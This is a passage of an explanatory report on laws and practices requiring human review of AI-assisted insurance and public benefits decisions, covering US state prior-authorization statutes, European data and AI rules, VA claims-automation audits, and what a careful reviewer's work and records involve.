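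The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) restricts automated downcoding, where a doctor bills for a long, complex visit and the insurer pays for a shorter one. The act bars insurers from using an automated tool to downcode a claim on grounds of medical necessity unless an employee or contractor reviews the patient's medical record. It also bars doctors from submitting a claim by automated means unless a person involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it.

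Most of these rules apply only to refusals and reductions. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) expressly allows algorithms to approve requests. California's position is less clear. Its Physicians Make Decisions Act, which AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) reproduces in full, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. It also requires a licensed clinician to make every "determination of medical necessity", which seems to include favourable ones. But another paragraph of the same section lets a health plan's staff approve requests and doesn't mention a licence. Insurers that automate approvals in California are probably relying on that paragraph.

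The state laws also leave out many refusals. They do not necessarily cover administrative decisions, such as whether a plan excludes a treatment altogether, according to KFF. They are also health insurance laws, so they do not cover home insurance claims. Florida's House Bill 527 would have gone much further by barring insurers from paying, as well as denying, claims solely on the basis of AI, but it died in committee in March 2026, according to a legal review on Mondaq.

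### The reviewer must be qualified

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act allows any licensed health professional, not only a physician, to refuse a request if they are competent to evaluate the clinical issues in it. Washington's law is similar, though its sponsor, Senator Tina Orwall, argued in the Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026) that only physicians should have this power because they have sworn to do no harm.

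Iowa's requirements are stricter. If a physician made the request, only a physician in the same or a similar specialty, with the training to treat the condition, may deny or downgrade it. If another kind of clinician made the request, the reviewer must come from a similar specialty and have experience with the condition or the service. The requesting clinician can then ask to speak with a qualified reviewer, and the conversation must take place within seven business days of the notice of denial. Nobody involved in the original denial may decide an appeal.

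The Utah Legislature's *Health Insurance Preauthorization Amendments* (2026) concerns reviewers' knowledge more than their credentials. The person who refuses a request must know the patient's condition or consult a specialist who does. The act is stricter about appeals by physicians, which must be reviewed by a physician, or by a pharmacist if the dispute is about a drug. In Indiana, the employee who reads the record before a downcoding needs no clinical qualification.

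Federal rules also vary by programme. In Medicare Advantage, a health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity. In Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, plans must have "an individual" with appropriate expertise make any decision to deny, but KFF notes that the regulations do not directly address automation.

### The judgement must be the reviewer's own

A qualified person can still copy the machine's answer. Utah's act therefore requires the person refusing a request to exercise "independent medical judgment" and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. Oddly, a reviewer who lacks knowledge of the condition and consults a specialist is exempt from the first duty, presumably because she is using the specialist's judgment, but she still may not rely solely on the specialist's recommendation.

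Two nearly identical bills in Pennsylvania would go further than Utah. According to Mondaq, a health professional would have to review the patient's records, document the assessment, and make a judgement independent of the AI's recommendation before refusing. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) reports that legislators tabled the House version in May.

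Georgia's wording is softer. Software may not "supersede" the clinical peer's judgement. This protects reviewers who disagree with the software but requires little of those who go along with it. Alabama's 2026 law falls between the two. It treats the AI's conclusions as supplemental, and a licensed professional must evaluate them in light of the patient's circumstances and the treating doctor's recommendation.

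Oklahoma's House Bill 3675 would have required a "qualified human professional" to review an AI's decision before it became final. But according to Mondaq's analysis, the bill did not require the professional to exercise independent judgement or prevent reliance on the AI's output. The bill did not become law. The last action listed on FastDemocracy's *HB 3675* (2026) is its referral to the House Rules Committee in February.

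### The patient's own circumstances must count

Washington and California require the reviewing clinician to review and consider the requesting doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. In both states, the software must also take account of the same kind of information about the patient, and it may not base its determination solely on group data.

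A prediction based on group data may be accurate for patients in general but wrong for an individual. Suppose most patients go home from a rehabilitation unit within 17 days of a hip operation, and software recommends that an insurer stop paying on day 18. One patient has fallen twice on the ward and lives alone up three flights of stairs. The prediction may be wrong for her because of these facts, which are in the nurses' notes.

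Medicare Advantage plans have worked under a similar rule for longer. KFF reports that regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 bar plans from deciding medical necessity with an algorithm that ignores individual circumstances. The Biden administration proposed further rules on bias in these plans' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalise them. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*, Colorado's 2026 law combines the two duties by requiring that decisions made with AI rest on the patient's own clinical history and that a licensed clinician personally review a medical-necessity denial before it takes effect.

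### The review must leave a record

Several states require insurers to disclose information about the reviewer. In Iowa, the reviewer signs a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal, and the requesting clinician also receives an attestation that lists the reviewer's board certifications, expertise and education, but no personal identifying information. In Washington, both the patient and the doctor receive a notice with the reviewer's credentials and specialty. In California, written refusals to doctors must give the responsible professional's name and direct telephone number.

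Other duties concern the software. Utah insurers must tell the state, their network of doctors and every member if they use AI to review requests. Indiana insurers must disclose when they use AI to refuse a prior authorization request or lower a billing code. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect a review company's automated system at any time.

From October 2026, Washington will also require all but the smallest health insurers to report each year what percentage of their prior authorization denials were "aided by artificial intelligence". The reporting section does not define "aided", so one insurer might count every denial in which a language model summarised the file, while another might count only those in which the software proposed the denial. It would be unwise to compare insurers on this figure until the commissioner settles the definition.

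A regulator can't learn much from any of these records about how well the reviewer did the work. A signature identifies who took responsibility, and a language model can draft the detailed reasons above it. Utah will collect the average and median time from request to decision, but a request that waits four days in a queue and gets one minute of attention will count as taking four days.

For insurance outside health, the main American guidance is a model bulletin that the NAIC adopted in 2023. By April 2026, at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. The bulletin covers both home and health insurance claims, and it restates that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the rules on unfair trade practices. Insurers should have written policies and controls for their AI, and regulators may ask for details of testing and audits, including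 for systems bought from vendors. The bulletin creates no general right to have a person decide a claim. In 2026 the NAIC also began piloting an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of standard questions state examiners can ask insurers about where they use AI and how they govern it.

### The same denial in Georgia and Utah

Suppose a doctor requests a spinal scan for a patient with back pain. The insurer's criteria call for six weeks of physiotherapy first. The therapy notes are on page 31 of a scanned file from a clinic in the patient's previous town, but the software misses them and recommends refusal. A physician employed by the insurer, who knows the condition well, takes 40 seconds to read the software's one-paragraph summary, agree with it and sign.

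This is probably enough to satisfy Georgia's new law. A clinical peer participated in the review before the refusal went out, and the software did not supersede her judgement, because she agreed with it. The section on AI sets no minimum for what counts as participating, though Georgia's other standards for utilization review also apply and might demand more.

The same 40-second review would violate Utah's law. The physician has the required knowledge, but she consulted only the software's recommendation and a summary from the same software. She relied solely on another source, and it is hard to see what independent medical judgement she exercised. To comply, she would have to open the file and decide for herself whether the patient needed the scan. She might still miss page 31 and wrongly refuse the scan, but the review could be lawful, because the statute governs how she decides and cannot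 guarantee a correct decision.

The insurer's records might look identical in both states, with the same signature under the same reasons. A Utah regulator would need the system's logs to find out that the reviewer never opened the scanned file.

The table applies the same test to six states, going by the wording of their AI laws alone.

| State | Who must review | What the reviewer must do | Is reading only the software's recommendation enough? | In force |
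|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Licensed physician, or another competent licensed professional | Consider the doctor's recommendation, the history and the circumstances | No | 2025 |
| Washington | Licensed physician or other licensed health professional | The same | No | June 2026 |
| Indiana (reduced codes only) | Any employee or contractor | Review the medical record | No | July 2026 |
| Iowa | Clinician in the same or a similar specialty | Make the decision and sign the reasons | Unclear | January 2027 |
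| Utah | Someone who knows the condition, or consults a specialist who does | Use independent medical judgement, with an exception | No | January 2027 |
| Georgia | A person or review company, with a clinical peer taking part | Not specified | Probably | January 2027 |

The date given for Iowa is when its rules on reviewers begin to apply. Its ban on using AI as the sole basis for a decision took effect in July 2026. Indiana's rule is better than one might expect because its reviewer, who needs no licence, must look at the record. Georgia requires a clinician but does not require the clinician to look at anything. An unqualified employee who read page 31 would help the patient with the missing therapy notes more than a specialist who did not.

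### Employer plans and the threat from federal law

Many patients cannot use these state laws. Most American workers with health cover through their job belong to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays the claims and often hires an insurer only to administer them. The federal Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) exempts such plans from most state insurance law, and KFF expects it would also override state rules on AI in claims review. Two patients in Utah with cards from the same insurer could therefore have different rights to an independent review.

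ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim. The Department of Labor, which enforces the law, has yet to explain what that means when software does part of the review, but one of its cases hints at an answer. The department alleged that a large claims administrator had denied claims automatically and in bulk, without evaluating medical necessity for each one, and that this violated both the claims rules and the administrator's duty to act in members' interests. The case ended in a settlement that set up a fund for people whose claims were improperly denied, so there is no court ruling for others to rely on. Patients have also brought class actions over the use of specific algorithms in claims denials, arguing that nobody assessed their cases individually and that insurers disclosed too little about the algorithms and the data behind them. Those cases were still pending in May 2026,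 according to KFF.

A December 2025 executive order set up a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that the Trump administration considers "cumbersome". The administration also wants Congress to override such laws. Its proposal would spare general state consumer protection laws, but KFF said in May 2026 that it was unclear whether rules on claims review would survive.

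A rule's wording may affect how easily a state can defend it. Utah's duty of independent judgement does not mention AI, and neither does Washington's rule that only a licensed clinician may deny a request on medical grounds, so the states could defend both as the kind of insurance regulation they have always had. Washington's separate sentence forbidding AI to be the sole means of denying care would be easier to challenge.

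### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law bases its protection on individuals' rights over their personal data, so it covers property claims as well as health claims. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply where a contract makes the automated decision necessary, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the claimant can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. American state laws typically require a human review before a claim is refused, whereas under these exceptions a European claimant may have to ask for one afterwards.

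A December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for insurers to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a fraud score that an insurer buys from a vendor. If adjusters nearly always refuse claims above a certain score, the law may treat producing the score as the decision, even though an adjuster signed the letter.

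The United Kingdom rewrote its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging that must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Under this test, the 40-second signature on the spinal scan would probably not count as meaningful involvement.

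The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, these systems must allow the people overseeing them to understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, such as an agency's software for assessing benefit claims, and systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not include software that settles motor or home claims or, on a natural reading, software that decides health claims without setting anyone's premium. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

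The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published advice on making oversight work in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The paper offers no legal interpretation, but it is more direct than the statutes about the limits of a reviewer's sign-off. It proposes a "presumption of automation by default" where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation should then treat the system as if it were deciding alone and build in effective oversight to match. Drawing on earlier research, the paper lists four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs a means of overriding the system, enough information to evaluate its output, real authority to disagree, and intentions that fit the role.

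The EDPS gives two examples from public benefits. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated demands that people repay benefits. Many processed the notices without a proper review, in part because internal targets rewarded volume. Both schemes would have formally met a legal requirement that a person be involved.

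### The case for mandatory review, and the case against

Legislators who support these laws argue mainly from the patient's point of view. Kay Kirkpatrick, the retired orthopaedic surgeon who sponsored Georgia's bill, told WSB-TV that somebody should look at the information before an insurer turns down treatment a doctor has ordered. In a statement from Senator Becker's office, the president of the California Medical Association said AI should never replace the expertise and compassion of a trained physician. Washington's legislature, which passed its bill with no votes against, gave a less medical reason, that patients often cannot tell who made a decision about their care. Requiring a named or credentialed person to make the decision gives patients and their doctors someone to question.

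Insurers have accepted much of this, and many pledged in 2025 to have medical professionals review prior authorization denials that involve clinical issues. The dispute is more about cost and detail. In the earlier example of approve-only automation, 1,400 of an insurer's 10,000 monthly requests are proposed refusals. If a clinician spends 20 minutes on each, the reviews take about 470 hours a month, the full-time work of three clinicians. At one minute each, they take 23 hours. Iowa's requirement for a matching specialty adds to the cost, particularly for a small insurer that sees only a few requests a year in a field such as paediatric neurology.

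Washington gives insurers three calendar days to decide an ordinary electronic request and one day for an urgent one, so they need qualified clinicians available at short notice. Software can help by preparing the file. Aetna's parent company, CVS Health, told PYMNTS that an AI tool had cut processing time by more than 20% for complex claims that need manual review. This is evidence for using AI alongside reviewers, which all of these laws allow, but little evidence for replacing them.

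An insurer that operates in many states can also object that it must meet a different standard in each. The Trump administration makes the same complaint about state AI laws in general. The insurer could meet the strictest rules everywhere by having a clinician from the same specialty read the record and reach an independent view, but it would be paying to meet Iowa's standard in states that never adopted it.

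The EDPS raises a different objection, which applies even if reviewers are cheap and plentiful. Organisations may treat human oversight as a reason to use a defective system and put off the testing and repairs it needs. California and Washington partly guard against this by requiring insurers to review their software's performance periodically, in addition to reviewing individual refusals. Georgia's new section has no such requirement of its own, although any AI tool must be part of a review plan that meets the state's existing standards.

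## What the reviewer does with a claim, step by step

Laws that require human review mostly leave the reviewer's work undefined. A review has eight steps: the reviewer opens the source documents, checks the facts, judges cause and coverage, checks the amount, compares the result with the software's, decides, records the reason, and escalates anything above their authority. Suppose that this time the software recommends refusing the entire kitchen claim because the leak was gradual.

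### From the documents to a decision

The adjuster starts with the documents themselves, to catch anything a summary has left out. She needs the plumber's invoice, the photographs, the contractor's estimate and the policy wording in force on the day of the loss. She also needs a list of what the software read, so she can see whether it skipped anything.

She then checks each fact that decides the claim against the page it came from, which is quick if the software links the two. This check would catch misread dates, duplicated entries and figures of the wrong kind. In the kitchen file, the invoice records both a split supply line and dark, soft wood, but the software picked up only the wood.

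A decision can be wrong even when its facts are right, so the reviewer judges cause and coverage in a separate step. She decides how much of the damage came from the split line and which clause applies to the rest. She may need information that isn't in the file, for example from a call to the plumber.

To check the amount, she goes through the estimate line by line, with the limits, the deductible and any earlier payments in front of her. She looks for excluded items left in and for the same loss paid twice. She also has to decide how much of the work is to repair old rot.

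The reviewer looks at the software's recommendation only after reaching her own answer. Mello and colleagues warn that machine-made summaries may give medical reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer, and a recommendation seen first could do the same. Comparing the two answers can expose her mistakes as well as the software's, since the software may have found an exclusion that she overlooked. However, if the insurer sends reviewers only proposed refusals, she knows the recommendation as soon as a claim reaches her queue. Mixing in some proposed payments, such as those picked for random audit, would fix this.

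The reviewer may decide to pay the claim, pay it in part, refuse it or ask for more evidence. Reviewers under pressure may neglect to ask for more evidence, which leads to premature refusals. She should also read the letter that will go out. Thomas (2026), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told Congress that the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had found legal or procedural problems in almost all the automated decisions and letters on death benefits that it examined, especially in legally required notices.

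Finally, she records her reasons. If she may approve payments of up to $10,000 alone, she sends the $13,200 to a senior authoriser.

### The blood pressure summaries

A reviewer can skip the first of these steps despite a clear duty to take them all. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) examined an early case. In December 2021, VA began using software on claims from veterans who already received compensation for high blood pressure and said it had got worse. Previously, one employee gathered the evidence and another, the rater, decided the claim. The software took over the first employee's initial search, extracting blood pressure readings and medications from the records and putting them on a summary sheet for the rater.

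The sheet carried a notice that it did not cover every source and that the rater had to check the others by hand. Raters told the inspectors there was still a risk that they would use only the sheet.

The inspectors re-examined 60 of the 183 claims completed by September 2022. They found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence on 28 of the sheets, and 16 of the 60 decisions were inaccurate. One sheet gave a reading from January 1902, decades before the veteran's birth, and listed oxygen levels as blood pressure. Another showed two readings from the same day, one of them high enough for a larger payment. The file held a third reading that was too low. VA rates the condition on the predominant reading, and only one of the three supported an increase, but the rater granted it, apparently from the sheet alone.

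*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, says that a person can notice an error only if the information is available and she detects it and interprets it correctly. The blood pressure sheets failed on all three conditions. One reading was missing, the oxygen levels were mixed in with pages of genuine readings, and the rater could not tell from the sheets whether a high reading came from an emergency room visit. Opening the file would have helped in each case.

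Still, the inspectors blamed the wrong decisions mainly on guidance. VA's manual called for three readings at a disability examination, but a project leader emailed raters that one reading could be enough. Raters said they would decide the same claim differently inside and outside the project. One rater refused an increase based on a single reading when the rater should have ordered an examination. VA later checked 35 automated claims decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correcting. The inspectors also had no comparison group of claims decided without a summary sheet, so the 16 errors do not show how much harm the sheets did.

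VA's own checks missed most of this. Its quality reviewers looked at 167 sheets and reported 100% accuracy, even for sheets that the inspectors had found deficient. A contractor then examined 37 sheets and found errors on every one. VA's lawyers saw little risk in relying on a single reading, partly because the rater had to review all the evidence "meticulously" whatever the sheet contained.

### What has changed since 2023

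In January 2023, VA's offices agreed that a claim for an increase needs three readings or an examination. The online entry for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* lists all four recommendations as closed. VA satisfied the recommendation on consistent guidance in November 2024, the one on quality assurance in September 2025, and the two on the accuracy of the sheets and measuring speed in December 2025.

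Meanwhile the tool, now called Automated Decision Support, has spread far beyond blood pressure, covering more than 170 diagnostic codes by May 2026, according to The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military. KSL's *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims* reports that VA was using it on up to 50,000 claims a month by April 2026 and plans to use it on 90% of claims by the end of 2027. Before a rater sees the file, the tool also determines whether the evidence is sufficient or the veteran needs another examination. It does not decide the rating, and VA officials say it makes no decisions, but a claim that goes forward without a necessary examination may be wrongly denied.

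KSL also reports that VA's count of evidence-gathering errors, which are found only when veterans appeal, rose from about 66,000 in fiscal year 2021 to 329,000 in 2026. VA says there is no evidence that the tool causes errors and notes that these appeals quadrupled. More appeals would explain a higher count, but they less easily explain why senior reviewers sent back 35% of the decisions they looked at, up from 23%. The cause remains unclear because VA's statistics do not separate human errors from automated ones, and the department hired more than 10,000 new claims staff over the same period.

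### Should a reviewer get a summary at all?

Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that they use AI only to approve straightforward requests. A medical professional would assess the complex ones without an AI-made summary of the file or a recommended denial, "even if less time is saved". They cite the effect of these aids on reviewers' judgement and concerns that insurers, to cut costs, press reviewers to follow the software's recommendations.

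Veterans' claims files can run to hundreds and sometimes thousands of pages. At half a minute a page, a 1,000-page file takes more than eight hours to read. Few agencies will pay for that on every claim, so a reviewer without a summary will often skim and may miss as much as the software does.

VA's shorter processing times are limited evidence that using software to condense records saves time. GovExec's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026) reports that the average claim took 81 days in April 2026, down from 141 in January 2025, but overtime and earlier hiring contributed to the drop. FedScoop reported in July that 80% of the 600,000 pending claims were at the evidence-gathering stage, much of which consists of waiting for records and examinations. Software can shorten that wait by collecting documents, and an agency could keep that function without using software to condense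 them. Jason Anderson, a former rater, told The War Horse that the tool let him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had left out.

A search tool may be a better compromise. U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs* describes software that VA uses to locate information in veterans' evidence folders. A nurse reviewing the request for a spinal scan could search for physiotherapy and go straight to page 31. She might choose the wrong search term, but she would see the original record in context. An index of every document by date, with links, would also show her which ones she hasn't opened.

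The Stanford proposal also requires someone to separate complex requests from simple ones before anybody has read the file. In practice, software would do this, and it would probably have classified the spinal scan request as simple because it had missed the therapy notes.

Neither side has much data. Mello and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well these tools work in insurance, and VA has published no comparison of raters working with and without a summary. For now, it seems reasonable to let reviewers use summaries for claims that the software proposes to pay, and to require them to read the source documents for any refusal. VA had planned a tool that would go further than summarising and suggest a rating for staff to approve, but it told The War Horse that it had paused the project indefinitely.

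### Authority to override, and its limits

The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VBA’s Process for System Overrides* (2026) shows how VA raters overrule their rating software. The software uses fixed rules to calculate ratings and dates, and to warn when a decision appears to break a regulation. Raters can change the result or go past the warning if they give a justification. The inspectors estimated that raters did so about 50,800 times between April and September 2024, and checked a sample of 244.

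| What the rater overrode | Estimated overrides | Sample | Inspectors' finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against an unnecessary re-examination | 660 | 137 | 75% unwarranted or badly justified |
| Warning against rating the same symptoms twice | 25,900 | 61 | 36% unwarranted or badly justified |
| Prompt to consider an extra payment for housebound veterans | 11,400 | 10 | All warranted |
| Calculated disability rating | 12,600 | 24 | All warranted |
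| Calculated start date for payments | 160 | 12 | All warranted |

Raters mishandled about 9,900 of 26,600 overrides of the two kinds of warning that produced problems. In roughly 5,200 of these, the rater should have heeded the warning, and in the other 4,700 the override was right but the justification was inadequate. One rater cited foot pain for both a 30% rating for flat feet and a 10% rating for plantar fasciitis, an inflammation under the heel, and the veteran was overpaid by about $3,700. Another continued a temporary 100% rating and ordered a new examination when the regulation called for a drop to 10%, which led to about $16,000 in overpaid benefits.

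On these estimates, about nine in ten of all the overrides were correct. That figure is uncertain. If one in four of the housebound overrides had been wrong, a sample of ten would still have contained no errors about 6% of the time. In a separate evaluation, VA's own staff judged only about 64% of overrides of the calculated rating to be accurate. At that rate, 24 correct overrides in a row would be extremely unlikely, so the two teams probably applied different standards or looked at different kinds of case.

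The inspectors examined only overrides, so they could not count the raters who accepted a wrong result. This matters because an earlier inspector general's report had found that the calculator produced inaccurate start dates. An agency that reviews only overrides will teach its staff that accepting the system's result is safer.

VA required quality teams to review overrides from January 2018 but ended the reviews in February 2019, after finding that sorting the data was laborious and that most overrides were correct. One office had more than 15,000 overrides awaiting review. VA had also not published any guidance on what counts as a valid justification. When the inspectors asked, it said that a justification should explain why the action has "a correct, acceptable, or reasonable basis". VA has accepted all five recommendations, which include written guidance, individual feedback to raters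 and a replacement for the old reporting dashboard, due by the end of December 2026.

The limits on a reviewer's authority should depend on what she is overriding. A rating or a repair cost is an estimate, and she can replace it if the evidence supports a different one. A rule against paying twice for the same symptom is law, and she may override a warning based on it only when the software has applied the rule to the wrong facts, such as when two foot conditions cause different symptoms. Insurers can also set different limits depending on whether the change favors the claimant. An adjuster might be allowed to change a proposed refusal to a payment of up to $10,000 on her own, but need a colleague's agreement to change a proposed payment to a refusal.

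### One kitchen, two records

In the kitchen claim the adjuster overrides the software's refusal. A poor record of her review might read:

> Disagree with system. Leak was sudden. Pay $13,200.

A good one might read:

> I opened the plumber's invoice, all the photographs, the estimate and the policy. The invoice records a split supply line and dark, soft wood behind the cabinets. I phoned the plumber, who says the line failed recently and the rot is older. The system cited the wood but left out the split line. The floor and lower cabinets are covered as sudden damage. The rot ($2,600) is excluded as gradual deterioration, and the better worktop ($2,200) is not owed. Subtracting these and the $1,000 deductible from $19,000 leaves $13,200. That is above my limit, so I sent it for authorisation. The plumber has kept the failed part so that we can seek recovery from the maker.

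Both records lead to the same payment, and the first may have followed an equally careful review, but it does not show that. With only the first record, the senior authoriser would have to start again or sign on trust. The insurer could not explain the $2,600 to the homeowner if she disputed it, and the staff trying to recover the money from the maker of the supply line would not know that the part still existed. The good record also identifies the document that the software misread, which someone could later use to correct the software.

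If the adjuster had accepted the refusal, writing only "agree with system" would also be inadequate. The claims software can log which documents she opened and for how long, so she doesn't have to type this herself, but the log cannot show that she understood them. A small, undisputed payment needs only the log and a line of text, while a refusal or an override needs the full account.

### Who answers for what

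When several people have a part in a claim, each needs a defined responsibility. Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring system and found a risk that two people, both formally in charge of oversight, would each leave the work to the other. The same could happen with an adjuster and a senior authoriser.

| Role | Work | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Takes the claim through the eight steps | The facts, the judgement and the record in this claim |
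| Senior authoriser | Checks the disputed or costly points against the documents | Approving what exceeds the first reviewer's authority |
| Quality reviewer | Re-decides a sample of finished claims, including ones where the reviewer agreed with the software | Measuring reviewers' accuracy and telling them about errors |
| Appeals reviewer | Decides afresh, having taken no part in the first decision | The final internal answer to the claimant |
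| Owner of the model | Sets thresholds, tests each version, fixes recurring errors | What the software reads, leaves out and recommends |

Quality reviewers at VA check three to five randomly chosen claims per rater each month. VA told Congress in April 2026 that its accuracy was above 94% when each medical condition is counted separately, but it was 83.31% when whole claims are counted. VA prefers the first measure because it shows where in a claim the mistakes occur. The second is closer to a veteran's chance of getting an entirely correct decision. If one claim in six contains an error, a random sample of four will contain no errors almost half the time, so a single month's results are weak evidence of a rater's accuracy.

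An appeals reviewer who works from the same summary as the first reviewer provides little independent review, since both will miss whatever the summary leaves out. KSL describes a 2025 case in which VA had denied a veteran's asthma claim without an examination. The Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the service treatment records, and sent the claim back.

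Organisations leave the role of model owner vacant more easily than any other. When the inspectors showed the leaders of the blood pressure project the wrong decisions in 2022, the leaders said they had not known about them and would have to work out whether the software or the raters were at fault. VA later declined to tie its checks on the sheets to the accuracy of final decisions, saying the two were not directly linked. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, call a consequential choice an "unclaimed decision" if nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. They write about clinical AI, but their examples include choosing a threshold, which a claims department does when it sets the score above which no person looks at a claim.

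Robert Orifici, a senior technology official at VA, told Congress in July that a trained employee decides every disability claim. That makes the employee, called a rater, accountable for the decision. But if the software fails to retrieve a document and doesn't flag it as missing, the rater can't reasonably be held accountable for the omission, so someone with the power to change the software must be.

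## The knowledge and training reviewers need

A reviewer can follow every step and still pass an error that she doesn't know how to recognise. Recognising errors depends on four kinds of skill, and few people start the job with all four. These are knowledge of the subject (medicine, construction, vehicle repair), knowledge of policy terms and law, knowledge of how the particular software fails, and the ability to write a reason that other people can check.

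### What each skill lets a reviewer catch

Subject knowledge lets a reviewer judge evidence that the file does not explain. An adjuster who has worked on houses knows that wood takes months to turn dark and soft, so a supply line that split over a weekend cannot have rotted it. A reviewer who has worked in a body shop knows that a light knock can bend the brackets behind a bumper, where a photograph won't show the damage.

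People probably add most at present by judging what happened and why. The four claims experts in *InsClaimBench* got this right in 97.6% of their files. Of the three larger judgements, it was the one the experts did best on and the language models did worst on. The gap may differ on real files.

A builder reviewing the kitchen claim could describe the kitchen accurately and still pay $2,600 for rot that the policy excludes. Reviewers must also know the policy's exclusions, the exceptions to them and the state's rules on handling claims. Deloitte, a consultancy that interviewed the chief claims officers of 17 US property and casualty insurers, reports that new graduates are often comfortable with the software but struggle with these points.

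Reviewers who can't check everything need to know how the software fails so they can decide what to check. If it reads scanned pages badly, for example, a reviewer can read the scans herself. Less obviously, the software may repeat a reviewer's own mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in a survival exercise with an AI assistant's help. The assistant tended to give better advice to people whose first answers were better, and the more of a person's mistakes it repeated, the worse the final ranking. A reviewer who types "this looks like a slow leak" before asking for the software's assessment may therefore mistake a repetition of her own error for independent confirmation.

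A well-written reason lets a colleague or the claimant find a mistake that the reviewer missed. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* (Kunz, von Allmen and colleagues, 2019) cites two Swiss surveys about psychiatrists' assessments of people claiming disability benefits. The respondents' main concern was that nobody could see how the psychiatrists got from their findings to their judgement.

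| Claim | Subject knowledge | Terms and law | Software failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water damage at home | How pipes fail and wood rots | Sudden damage or gradual deterioration | Picks up only one of two causes in an invoice |
| Car collision | Hidden damage and repair methods | Fault, limits and the deductible | Prices only what the photographs show |
| Prior authorization | The patient's condition and its treatment | The insurer's clinical criteria | Misses notes in a scanned file |
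| Veteran's disability increase | What a reading or symptom means | The rating rules | Lists wrong or duplicate readings |
| Unemployment benefit | How employers record pay and departures | Which reasons for leaving a job qualify | Matches the person to someone else's wage record |

The right reviewer also depends on the purpose of the review. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim of the insurance broker Marsh argue in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that an organisation should decide why it wants a person involved before it picks one. For accuracy, it needs someone who knows the subject. For legal compliance, it needs someone who knows the rules, and for transparency, someone who understands how the AI works. If the purpose is fairness, the organisation must first define fairness and say how it will measure it. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time could not tell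 that the software refuses more claims from one postcode than another, so an analyst with access to all the decisions should check for this.

### Specialties, licences and accuracy

Several states require a reviewer from the requesting doctor's field for medical refusals, and the AMA (American Medical Association) counts laws of some kind on reviewers' qualifications in more than half the states. *Just 15% of doctors say prior auth "peers" deserve that title* (Henry, 2024) reports an AMA survey of 1,000 physicians. In it, 15% said that the "peer" an insurer offered them often or always had the right qualifications, and more than a third said rarely or never. These are the opinions of doctors on one side of a dispute, and the survey did not test whether reviewers from other fields made more wrong decisions.

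VA tried specialisation on a large scale after its inspector general found in 2018 that staff had wrongly processed almost half of the denied claims relating to military sexual trauma. It moved this work from 56 regional offices to five, later to eight, and finally to a single remote centre. VA OIG's *Implementation of a Military Sexual Trauma Operations Center Resulted in Minimal Change* (2025) estimated that about 51% of the centre's decisions still contained an error. The sample was 35 claims, so the true rate could be between about a third and two-thirds. In VA's own annual reviews, the accuracy of denials fell from 85.2% in fiscal year 2019 to 75.3% in 2024. Its quarterly spot checks, which began in January 2024, showed accuracy rising, though for denials it remained well below the 96% goal.

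This is weak evidence against the value of specialist knowledge, because VA had trouble recruiting people who had it. The centre also lost 22.6% of its claims staff in about nine months, three times the rate at the regional offices.

Physicians with suitable credentials can still differ greatly in how strict they are. In Taiwan, Wang, Chien and colleagues (2022), in *Removing anonymity protection and utilization review decisions*, had physicians review 1,457 claims that had already been reviewed anonymously, this time under a rule that disclosed reviewers' names. The share of claims on which the reviewer cut the payment fell from 33.6% to 13.7%. Senior doctors judged about 15% of the decisions inappropriate under both rules, but most errors were too harsh when reviewers were anonymous and too lenient when they were named. Years of practice made no consistent difference, though when counted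 by claim, the least experienced doctors were more often too lenient and less often too harsh than the most experienced.

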